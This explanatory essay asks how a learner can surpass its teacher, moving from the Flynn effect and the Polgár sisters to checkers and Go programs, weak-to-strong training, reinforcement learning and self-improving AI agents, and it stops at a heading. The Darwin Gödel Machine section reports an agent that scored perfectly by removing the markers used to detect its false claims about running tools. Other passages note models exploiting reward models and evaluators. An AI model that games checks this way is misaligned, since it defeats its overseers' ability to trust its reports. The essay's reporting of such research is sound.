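For most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on intelligence tests than its parents had. This rise is called the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put it at about three IQ points a decade. Scores rose even on vocabulary tests, which depend heavily on what people have learned. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports that scores on a German vocabulary test rose by about 2.3 points a decade between 1971 and 2007.

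Test-makers hide the rise in scores by resetting the average to 100 for each new edition. Over a generation of thirty years, the rise is nine points. Scored by the standards of their parents' test, the children of the couple who average 130 would average 124 instead of 115, and about a third would exceed 130 instead of 14%.

Genes can't have changed enough in thirty years to explain this. Researchers have suggested causes including better nutrition, smaller families, less lead in the blood, more schooling and greater familiarity with tests. Parents contributed to some of these, but mostly as voters, taxpayers and members of a richer society rather than within their own families.

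In several countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries and another that found them in thirteen countries worldwide. In Norway, scores rose until the mid-1990s, and then conscripts began to do worse at arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that researchers have blamed pocket calculators and out-of-date vocabulary tests, which may include words that were familiar in 1955 but are rarely used now.

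Similar doubts apply to the rise. At three points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, roughly where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of a generation that ran railways and fought elections. More probably, people have become much better at the kind of abstract puzzles used in tests, and somewhat better at thinking in general. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a warning that younger people who outperform older ones on similar tests are not necessarily "smarter". The recent Norwegian work also suggests that part of the change in scores comes from people specialising in some abilities at the expense of others.

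The psychologist Robert Howard looked for evidence outside the tests. In 1999 he observed that the world's best chess players were getting younger, and took this as a sign that intelligence was rising. *Rise of intelligence* accepts the observation but disputes the conclusion. Young players today have better books, computer opponents and databases of millions of games, so they could reach the top sooner without being more intelligent than their predecessors.

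### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, closely resembles the father in Ashby's example who wants a champion. He believed that the right training from an early age could make almost any healthy child outstanding. He and his wife Klára decided to demonstrate this on their own children and chose chess, where results are easy to measure. By most accounts he was only a modest player himself.

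According to Chess Daily News, a site run by the eldest daughter, Susan, the parents taught all three girls at home, eventually gave up their jobs, and collected 10,000 chess books. Susan became a grandmaster at 21. Judit, the youngest, became one at 15, the youngest anyone had done so at the time, and is still widely considered the strongest female player in history. Sofia, the middle sister, became an International Master, one title below grandmaster.

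László was a *weak teacher*, meaning one less able than the pupil is or becomes. He could not have shown his daughters most of the moves that made them famous. The books contained the ideas of several generations of masters. The girls also needed better opponents than their father, since the grandmaster title requires good results against other titled players. The rest came from practice, about 50,000 hours each by adulthood according to Slate Star Codex's *Hungarian Education III*. That would be nine hours a day for fifteen years, so the figure is probably too high, but they clearly practiced an extraordinary amount.

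The case is therefore good evidence that a parent can deliberately raise a child who far outplays him, but it doesn't show that he could have done it with any child, which is what László wanted to prove. The sisters shared parents as well as training, and parents clever and determined enough to carry out such a plan may also have passed on genes for those traits. No comparison family gave equally gifted girls an ordinary education, or ordinary girls this one. László announced his intentions in advance, which counts in his favour, but other ambitious parents have surely tried something similar without anyone hearing about it.

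Differences between the sisters do not settle the matter either. The sisters had similar training but reached different levels, which could reflect a difference in talent or the fact that Judit grew up with two strong players in the house, an advantage Susan never had.

Howard (2011), in *Does high-level intellectual performance depend on practice alone?*, tried to debunk the idea that the Polgárs show that practice is everything. According to Slate Star Codex, he pointed to many chess masters who had practised much less. Ericsson and Moxley (2012), in *A Critique of Howard's Argument for Innate Limits in Chess Performance*, disputed his wider claim that chess players have inborn limits. They argued that performance is explained by acquired skill and *deliberate practice*, meaning exercises designed to improve performance.

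Studies of many players are more informative than the example of one family. A reanalysis described by Burgoyne (2019) found that differences in deliberate practice account for about 34% of the differences in skill between chess players. A review of 88 studies put the figure for games in general at 26%. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* found that intelligence still helped to predict players' ratings after accounting for practice, and concluded that practice is necessary but not sufficient for reaching a very high level.

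But talent cannot be the whole explanation. Slate Star Codex points out that even if the sisters had IQs in the top 2%, millions of other people do too, and hardly any of them are among the world's best chess players. I suspect the Polgárs' success required both unusual children and an unusual upbringing, and that the upbringing was much rarer.

### Whose doing is it?

When a family moves to a new country, the youngest child often speaks the local language better than either parent within a few years. Her parents do not know the language well enough to have taught her. She learns it from classmates, teachers and television, and her brain picks up languages more easily than an adult's. But she would not have learned it if her parents had stayed in their old country, and they may have moved partly so that she would learn it.

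Parents who deliberately raise a child more able than themselves do so mostly by deciding where she lives, which school she goes to, what she spends her time on and whom she meets. Teachers choose the order of the lessons, set exercises and notice mistakes. Little of this requires the ability the child will eventually have. Her innate structure comes from evolution, through a recombination of her parents' genes, and she learns much of what she knows from other children and from writers, many of them long dead.

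Nobody can yet say precisely how much of the gain comes from genes and how much from environment. Adoption studies help because one couple provides the genes and another the home, but they may underestimate how much a home can matter, since agencies choose adoptive parents carefully and rarely place children in bad homes. Identical twins who grow up apart also help separate the two influences, but they are rare. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* mentions a recent study that found large IQ differences between some of these twins and attributed them mainly to schooling. In about twenty years, researchers will also be able to compare children whose parents selected them as embryos with siblings who were not selected.

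None of these studies would measure how much the teacher's own ability matters. An experiment to measure it would randomly assign several hundred beginners to strong or weak chess coaches, give them all the same books, opponents and hours of practice, and compare their ratings ten years later. If the two groups had similar ratings, the coach's strength would hardly matter, and a weak player could raise a champion as well as a strong one could. If the weak coaches' pupils stopped improving soon after overtaking their coaches, László Polgár's success would look much more like an exception.

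## Where a machine gets ability its makers lack

Researchers can control exactly what a machine learns from and see within days or weeks whether it ends up better than its teacher. Nobody is likely to run a similar experiment on people, such as assigning hundreds of children to weak chess coaches for ten years.

### A program that beat its author at checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that with 8 or 10 hours of practice it could learn to play better than he did.

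Samuel's checkers program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a sum of terms such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify the right weights, or even whether a term should count for or against a player.

To find the weights, the program played both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights during play. Suppose Alpha scored a position at 4, then looked ahead on its next turn and got a score of 9. Looking ahead makes a crude score more reliable because it shows captures that could only be estimated before. The earlier position was therefore probably better than its score indicated, and the terms that had counted in its favour needed more weight. If Alpha won the game, Beta took over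 its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a bad set.

In the first test, all the weights started equal. The program played extremely poorly for seven games and rather badly for the next seven. Fairly good amateurs who then tried it called it tricky but beatable, and after 28 games people described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel had not changed how it searched during those games, so the improvement came from better weights, not speed. Both may have contributed to its advantage over Samuel himself. After 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

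Samuel supplied the rules, the terms and the aim. He fixed one important term himself, the advantage in pieces, and noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would learn to lose its pieces as skilfully as possible. But he deliberately gave it no standard openings, and it learned good weights from the games. The program could not invent new terms, so it could only learn to weigh ideas Samuel already had.

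In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that an improved version still could not outplay the masters. The program Chinook won the world title in 1994, and in 2007 its developers proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play.

### Samuel's dispute with Wiener

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", contrary to the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He used the checkers program as evidence. Programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers, and people who played them found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

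Wiener also concluded that such machines partly escape their makers' control. People may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has finished. He compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman who wants his Greek slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, and cannot have both.

Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. Although his own program was Wiener's best example, he defended the popular view. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when the machine malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

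Samuel was right about his program's aim, since it played to win only because he had fixed the sign of one term. But Wiener was right about its ability, as Samuel's own paper shows. Samuel had not put in the good weights. Even if they followed from the rules of checkers and his instructions, that does not mean he knew them, as Turing had argued against Lovelace.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's fears. In drafts of a review for a collection of Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called them an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought later events had shown them to be largely unjustified. By then he readily agreed that computers would take over many tasks people had thought only humans could do. The remaining dispute was about danger, and whether to blame machines for human failings.

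### Learning Go from the rules

Samuel's program depended on a human list of what matters in checkers, but AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had no such list for Go. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

The program used a neural network that took a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. To choose a move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly or that had turned out well so far. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search raised it to 60%, training adjusted the network to give that move a higher probability next time. Training also brought the network's estimates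 of the winner closer to the actual results. The next search then started from better probabilities and estimates, and could find even better moves.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a slightly stronger version of itself, one that had time to search ahead through possible moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0.

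To find out what human examples contributed, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict strong human players' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a simple way of capturing stones that people teach to beginners.

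Much, but not all, of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from fast search. Its network was already a very strong player by judgment alone, with a rating of 3,055 without looking ahead at all. That was only 89 points below the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185, a superhuman level.

Its makers supplied the rules, the network's structure and the search method, but they did not need to be good at Go.

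A program trained by self-play learns most about the positions that arise when it plays itself, so it can be weak in others. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a top Go program trained by self-play. KataGo could fail to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. The following year an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the technique and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. A successor can evidently be far better than people at almost everything it has practised and still have weaknesses that a person can exploit.

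### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program that only imitates people can outdo them, using chess games from the website Lichess. They trained language models to predict the next symbol in the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or an image of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500.

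The chess models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses between possible moves. At a temperature of one, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data did. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move.

A perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of one, which means it plays each move as often as its teachers do, cannot beat the best of them. If every teacher contributes equally in every position, the quality of its moves is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. An imitator that always chooses the most common move can beat the best teacher, because its choice works like a vote among them.

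Suppose there are two plausible moves, and each player independently finds the better one 60% of the time. If three players vote, they choose it when all three find it or when exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With more players, the vote improves further. If each player is right only 40% of the time, it gets worse:

| Number of voters | Vote is right if each is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each is right 40% of the time |
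|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most people get it wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts about an invented world and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them got more than 80% of the facts right. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 disagreed with one another.

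Voting fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60 players out of 100 fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time, even though the other 40 would have avoided it. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that this pattern does not hold between 1,500 and 2,000. Players rated 1,500 make mistakes mostly because of things that people at that level do not understand.

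The gain also came from relatively few positions, probably those where a blunder would have decided the game. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find a solution no human expert could devise.

A model can also gain by learning from different people about different things. If a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, each gets 60% on an equal mix of questions. If each wrote half the text in each field, a model that copied them at a temperature of one would also get 60%. But if each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, the model would get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, this kind of gain is possible only if they tend to write more about the subjects they are better at.

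They also discuss a model that combines facts. One person knows whom a woman married, and another knows where her husband was born. Neither can say where the woman's husband was born unless they talk, but a model that has learned both facts and how such facts fit together might answer. The answer would be knowledge that no contributor had, though each had a piece of it. Of the examples here, this is the closest to Hume's shipbuilding, as if one carpenter had the experience of all the others.

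### When the pupil already knows

A model can outperform a single bad teacher if it already has knowledge the teacher lacks. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then used it to label new examples. It made many mistakes. They trained a much larger model only on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could do.

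They measured the result as the share of the gap recovered:

(pupil's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the pupil 76%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the pupil has recovered 16 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, or 80% of the gap. A pupil that only reproduced its teacher's answers would score 60% and recover none of it.

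When GPT-4 was the pupil and the teacher was a model at about GPT-2's level, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues encouraged the pupil to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's labels, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, pupils recovered little when the teacher was much weaker. They typically recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

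A pupil can become more accurate than the teacher it learns from. Suppose a spring stretches by 1, 2 and 3 centimetres under weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, but a careless teacher reports 1, 3 and 2. The pupil knows only that the right answers lie on a straight line, so it draws the line that best fits the reports, which gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The teacher's squared errors add up to 2, and the pupil's to 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is exactly the sum of the squared disagreements between pupil and teacher. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions, above all that the pupil is able to express the truth, the pupil's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree.

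But if the teacher reads every length one centimetre too high, the reports are 2, 3 and 4. These also lie on a straight line, so the pupil copies the mistake perfectly. The pupil's prior knowledge protects it from errors that conflict with that knowledge, but a systematic error can be consistent with it.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) later confirmed that the distribution of errors matters, finding that pupils gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from the pupils' own. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which would make this method, like voting, less useful over time.

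Also in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model without any teacher. They had the model label examples so that its labels were consistent with one another and each was easy to predict from the rest, then trained it on those labels. On some tasks this worked as well as training on correct answers. One task was to tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. The researchers put human accuracy at about 60%, and the model reached about 80%. The method failed when the researchers wanted the model to follow an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because the model could not guess a preference that nobody had told it about. In 2026, AI agents did their own research on how to learn from weak teachers.

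The pupil in these experiments got its ability from its earlier training, mostly on human writing. The weak teacher only had to indicate which of the pupil's abilities to use. This does not explain how a pupil could gain an ability missing from its training text. Burns and colleagues warned that the comparison with human teachers is imperfect, because a model trained on so much human writing may imitate human mistakes especially easily.

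### Rewards for right answers

Since late 2024, developers have greatly improved language models through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, including code that must pass tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way without first showing it examples of worked solutions. During training, the model's score on a difficult American high school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

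Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives a model new ability or makes it use what it had more reliably. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model with probability p of solving a problem in one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

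| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | over 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model much better at first attempts but removed its rare successes on problem B. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models for mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In one case, the original model led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

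An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) also seemed to support them. Rewarding one model's answers at random raised its score on 500 mathematical problems by about 21 points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found a partial explanation, which is that the model had probably seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's wording, it could complete more than half of them word for word. On newly generated problems, only rewards for correct answers helped.

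Allowing many attempts can also make a weak model look better than it is. The answers in that school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if the reasoning behind it was also sound, and the trained models kept their lead under this rule. But another AI model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes.

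In other experiments, training gave models abilities they did not seem to have before. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider variety of problems. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented operations on strings of letters, taught a model each one separately, and then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It became much better at applying three or more in a row, which it had almost never managed before. Training on correct examples of the same two-step problems did not have this effect, and neither did rewarding the model for single operations.

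Rewards can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes. In a thousand attempts at a problem, a model with a one in fifty chance of solving it will earn about twenty rewards, while a model with a one in a million chance will almost certainly earn none. A model can therefore learn to solve a very hard problem by first mastering easier ones that make success at the next step likely enough to be rewarded. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tested this on artificial problems where they controlled everything the model had learned before. Rewards extended what the model could solve in 128 attempts only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what it had mastered.

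Given these results, Yue and colleagues were probably right about the training runs they examined, but they did not find a limit on the method itself. If OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes solution is correct, it is an answer that no human text contained. It does not show how much of the solution came from rewards and how much from reading or from running thousands of agents.

Even bringing out an ability that a model already has can be a gain. A model that gives the right answer once in 256 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. If training makes it right nine times in ten, it has become better at selecting which of its ideas to pursue, and Ashby thought intelligence was this ability to select.

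### Learning from its own output

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games it had played against itself, but models don't always improve by studying their own work. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on real articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and continued in the same way. The models got steadily worse, a decline they called *model collapse*. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

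When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one word in every thousand is "heron". Each model writes a thousand words, and the next model learns how often to use each word by counting them. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the first thousand words contain no "heron", in which case no later model will ever use the word. If it survives, it faces a similar risk with each new model. In this simple case, the word has a 99.9% chance of eventually vanishing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only word left.

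Collapse depends on throwing the original text away. The models deteriorated much less when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the real data at each step. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all of it and added each generation's output. In a simple statistical model, the error then stays within about 1.6 times its original size however many generations follow, whereas it grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last. Keeping the original data makes collapse less of a threat in practice, but it prevents decline without producing improvement.

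The rules of Go determine who wins each game, and AlphaGo Zero learned from those results which moves were better. Shumailov's language models had no comparable signal to separate good sentences from bad ones, so they copied both.

A model might gain ability its makers lack by judging its own work, but early results were discouraging. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school arithmetic problems and correct any mistakes. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second, because it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. Models have since become much better at catching their own mistakes, but largely because developers trained them by rewarding answers that something other than the model had confirmed were right.

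Judging can help when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with factorisation. A model can also use a vote among its own attempts. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first, voting removed scattered errors, as it did with the chess players, and the model improved about as much as one rewarded for correct answers. After that, the reward encouraged only agreement. With longer training, the model learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the full reward, and its accuracy collapsed.

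An outside judge helps more, but it has limits too. Bingji Yi and colleagues (2025) analysed models that learn from their own output after a judge has removed the bad parts. The models improve at first, then settle towards what the judge believes, including any bias the judge has.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this for programming. Their model wrote small programming puzzles and tried to solve them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. It learned without any problems written by people and did better overall on tests of mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human problems. But the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it had less of a fresh start than AlphaGo Zero.

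### Tasks without a clear test

In every experiment where the machine surpassed its teachers, something other than the teachers' ability helped to sort good answers from bad ones. It was the result of a game, a program that checks answers, the machine's earlier knowledge, or the differences between people's mistakes, which let a vote filter many of them out. Only game results and checking programs can keep correcting the machine after it has surpassed every human. Voting stops helping once people share the remaining mistakes, and the machine's earlier knowledge eventually runs out.

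Developers often train a second model to predict human judges' ratings when no program can check the answer, as with writing a good novel. They then use its predictions as rewards. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a model is heavily optimized for such rewards. They used one large model in place of the human judge and trained smaller models to predict its scores. As another model learned to get higher scores from the smaller models, the large model's scores for its answers rose at first and then fell. Past a certain point, the model was getting better only at exploiting the smaller models' mistakes.

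Ability might instead carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models given extra training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics. Most of the models that improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. Models trained with rewards carried over more of their gains than models trained on worked solutions, which often got worse at unrelated tasks. The results for reward-trained models give some reason for hope, but the researchers could check the answers to the other tasks too.

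Forecasting lies somewhere in between, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and rewarded it according to how accurate its forecasts were. It became about as accurate as o1, a much more capable OpenAI model of the time. They didn't have to wait for the outcomes because they used events that had already happened but that the model had not read about. A maker could use the same method on old policies to try to build a machine that judges a policy's effects over thirty years better than any human. But there are far fewer old policies than games of Go, and each one happened only once.

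## Whether AI systems now build better AI systems

AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than the engineers who made it, but it can't write a Go program. A chain of successors like the one Good imagined needs a machine that is better than its makers at building AI. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that do part of the work of building AI.

A language model usually works inside ordinary software, called a *scaffold*, which gives it instructions, runs programs for it and keeps its notes. The model and its scaffold together make an *agent*. A better scaffold helps the same model complete more tasks, but changing what the model itself has learned requires changing its weights. An AI system that improves an agent may therefore be producing a more intelligent model, or only a better scaffold for an existing one.

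### Programs that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber designed his Gödel machine to rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was an improvement. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, a later system replaces the proof with tests. That system, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), starts with one simple programming agent and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, usually one with a high score and few descendants.
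2. Have a language model study a task the parent failed and suggest a change, which the parent then makes to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. Some of the changes were ordinary, such as viewing files a few lines at a time and trying several solutions before choosing one. The archive helped because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, and a stricter rule would have discarded them.

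Another version, in which the original agent made all the changes however good its descendants had become, improved less. In this narrow setting, an agent that was better at programming was also better at making agents, as an extendible chain of makers requires.

The tests could also mislead. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop claiming they had run tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

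The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so these gains came from improvements to the software around it. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change those rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some later systems can also edit the procedure that modifies them.

Improving a scaffold may only help up to a point. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the large model Kimi K3 read records of what small models had done on 48 tasks and proposed two changes to their scaffold in each round. Fixed rules excluded any change that noticeably lowered the average score or made certain failures more common. The researchers ran 13 rounds with a 4-billion-weight model and five with a 9-billion-weight model. The improvement reached a limit, and going further required training the weights.

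Companies now use this method on their own products. The Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model work on improving a programming scaffold for 100 rounds without help. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a 30% gain on the company's own tests.

### Speeding up one's own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, came closer to a system that improves itself. It keeps a population of programs for solving the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. The better programs are then used to produce the next round. This is directed selection, but the language model makes educated guesses about what to change, whereas Ashby relied on random changes.

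Google used AlphaEvolve to improve several parts of its computing. One change improved how work is scheduled in its data centres and recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Gemini models had generated these changes, so they helped speed up the training of their successors.

The faster calculation shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. This saving produces the same model slightly sooner, not a more intelligent one. Google could spend the saved time on more training, but the model would improve very little.

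People did more of the work than this procedure suggests. The user normally supplies the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If a program scores well by exploiting something the expert forgot to forbid, the expert has to write a better test.

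### Training another model

In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), AI agents further trained a model with 30 billion weights, which had already been trained on text, for a public challenge. The system ran four rounds, each with eight identical agents. One agent kept the standard training method to show how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the training data and instructions, started the training runs, fixed errors and tested the results. Each trial took several weeks on expensive chips.

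The final model scored 0.86 on the challenge's public leaderboard, where the top score was 0.87, and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. That is impressive for agents that worked without human help during the rounds. But public leaderboard scores can overstate a model's ability, because anyone who submits repeatedly may end up fitting the leaderboard's particular questions. The agents also carried nothing over from one round to the next, so the model they improved did not build the next one.

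*EvoTrainer* (2026) went a little further by letting an AI system change both the training and how it diagnosed problems in training. The resulting model scored 4.39 percentage points higher on a software test than one trained by human engineers.

In all these systems, people still chose the goal and either judged the results or wrote the test that did:

| System | Who chose the goal | What proposed the changes | How the changes were judged | What improved |
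|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | A language model and the agents | Programming tests | The scaffold around a fixed model |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Company researchers | M2.7 | The company's tests | A programming scaffold |
| AlphaEvolve | Google engineers | Gemini models | Automatic measurements that engineers specified | Data-centre software and the training process |
| A-Evolve-Training | The challenge's organisers | Eight AI agents | Test scores | The weights of another model |
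| EvoTrainer | Researchers | An AI system | Software tests and diagnostic tools | The weights of another model, and the tools for training it |

### What the laboratories report

The largest AI companies use their models for much more of the work of building AI systems than these experiments do. Outsiders know about this mainly from the companies' own disclosures, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes as patchy and voluntary.

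According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that the increase still implies researchers get more than twice as much done. In one common economic formula, if code counts for 40% of the job and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8⁰·⁴, or about 2.3, times the output. Kwa's argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Some of the extra code also does jobs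 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as tidying up old programs.

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the number 52, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. The speedup also doesn't make the small model more intelligent, but researchers who can train models faster can try more ideas.

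In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research problems, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a whole day on useless work.

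OpenAI also found that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

Later that month, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this claim is based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

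"Leads" therefore means less than it seems to, since a builder who puts up a house from a customer's brief description also "leads" in this sense, although the customer decided to have a house. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help. Anthropic had not reached that level in any of the work it measured. Its own models assigned the ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

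### Research with and without a score

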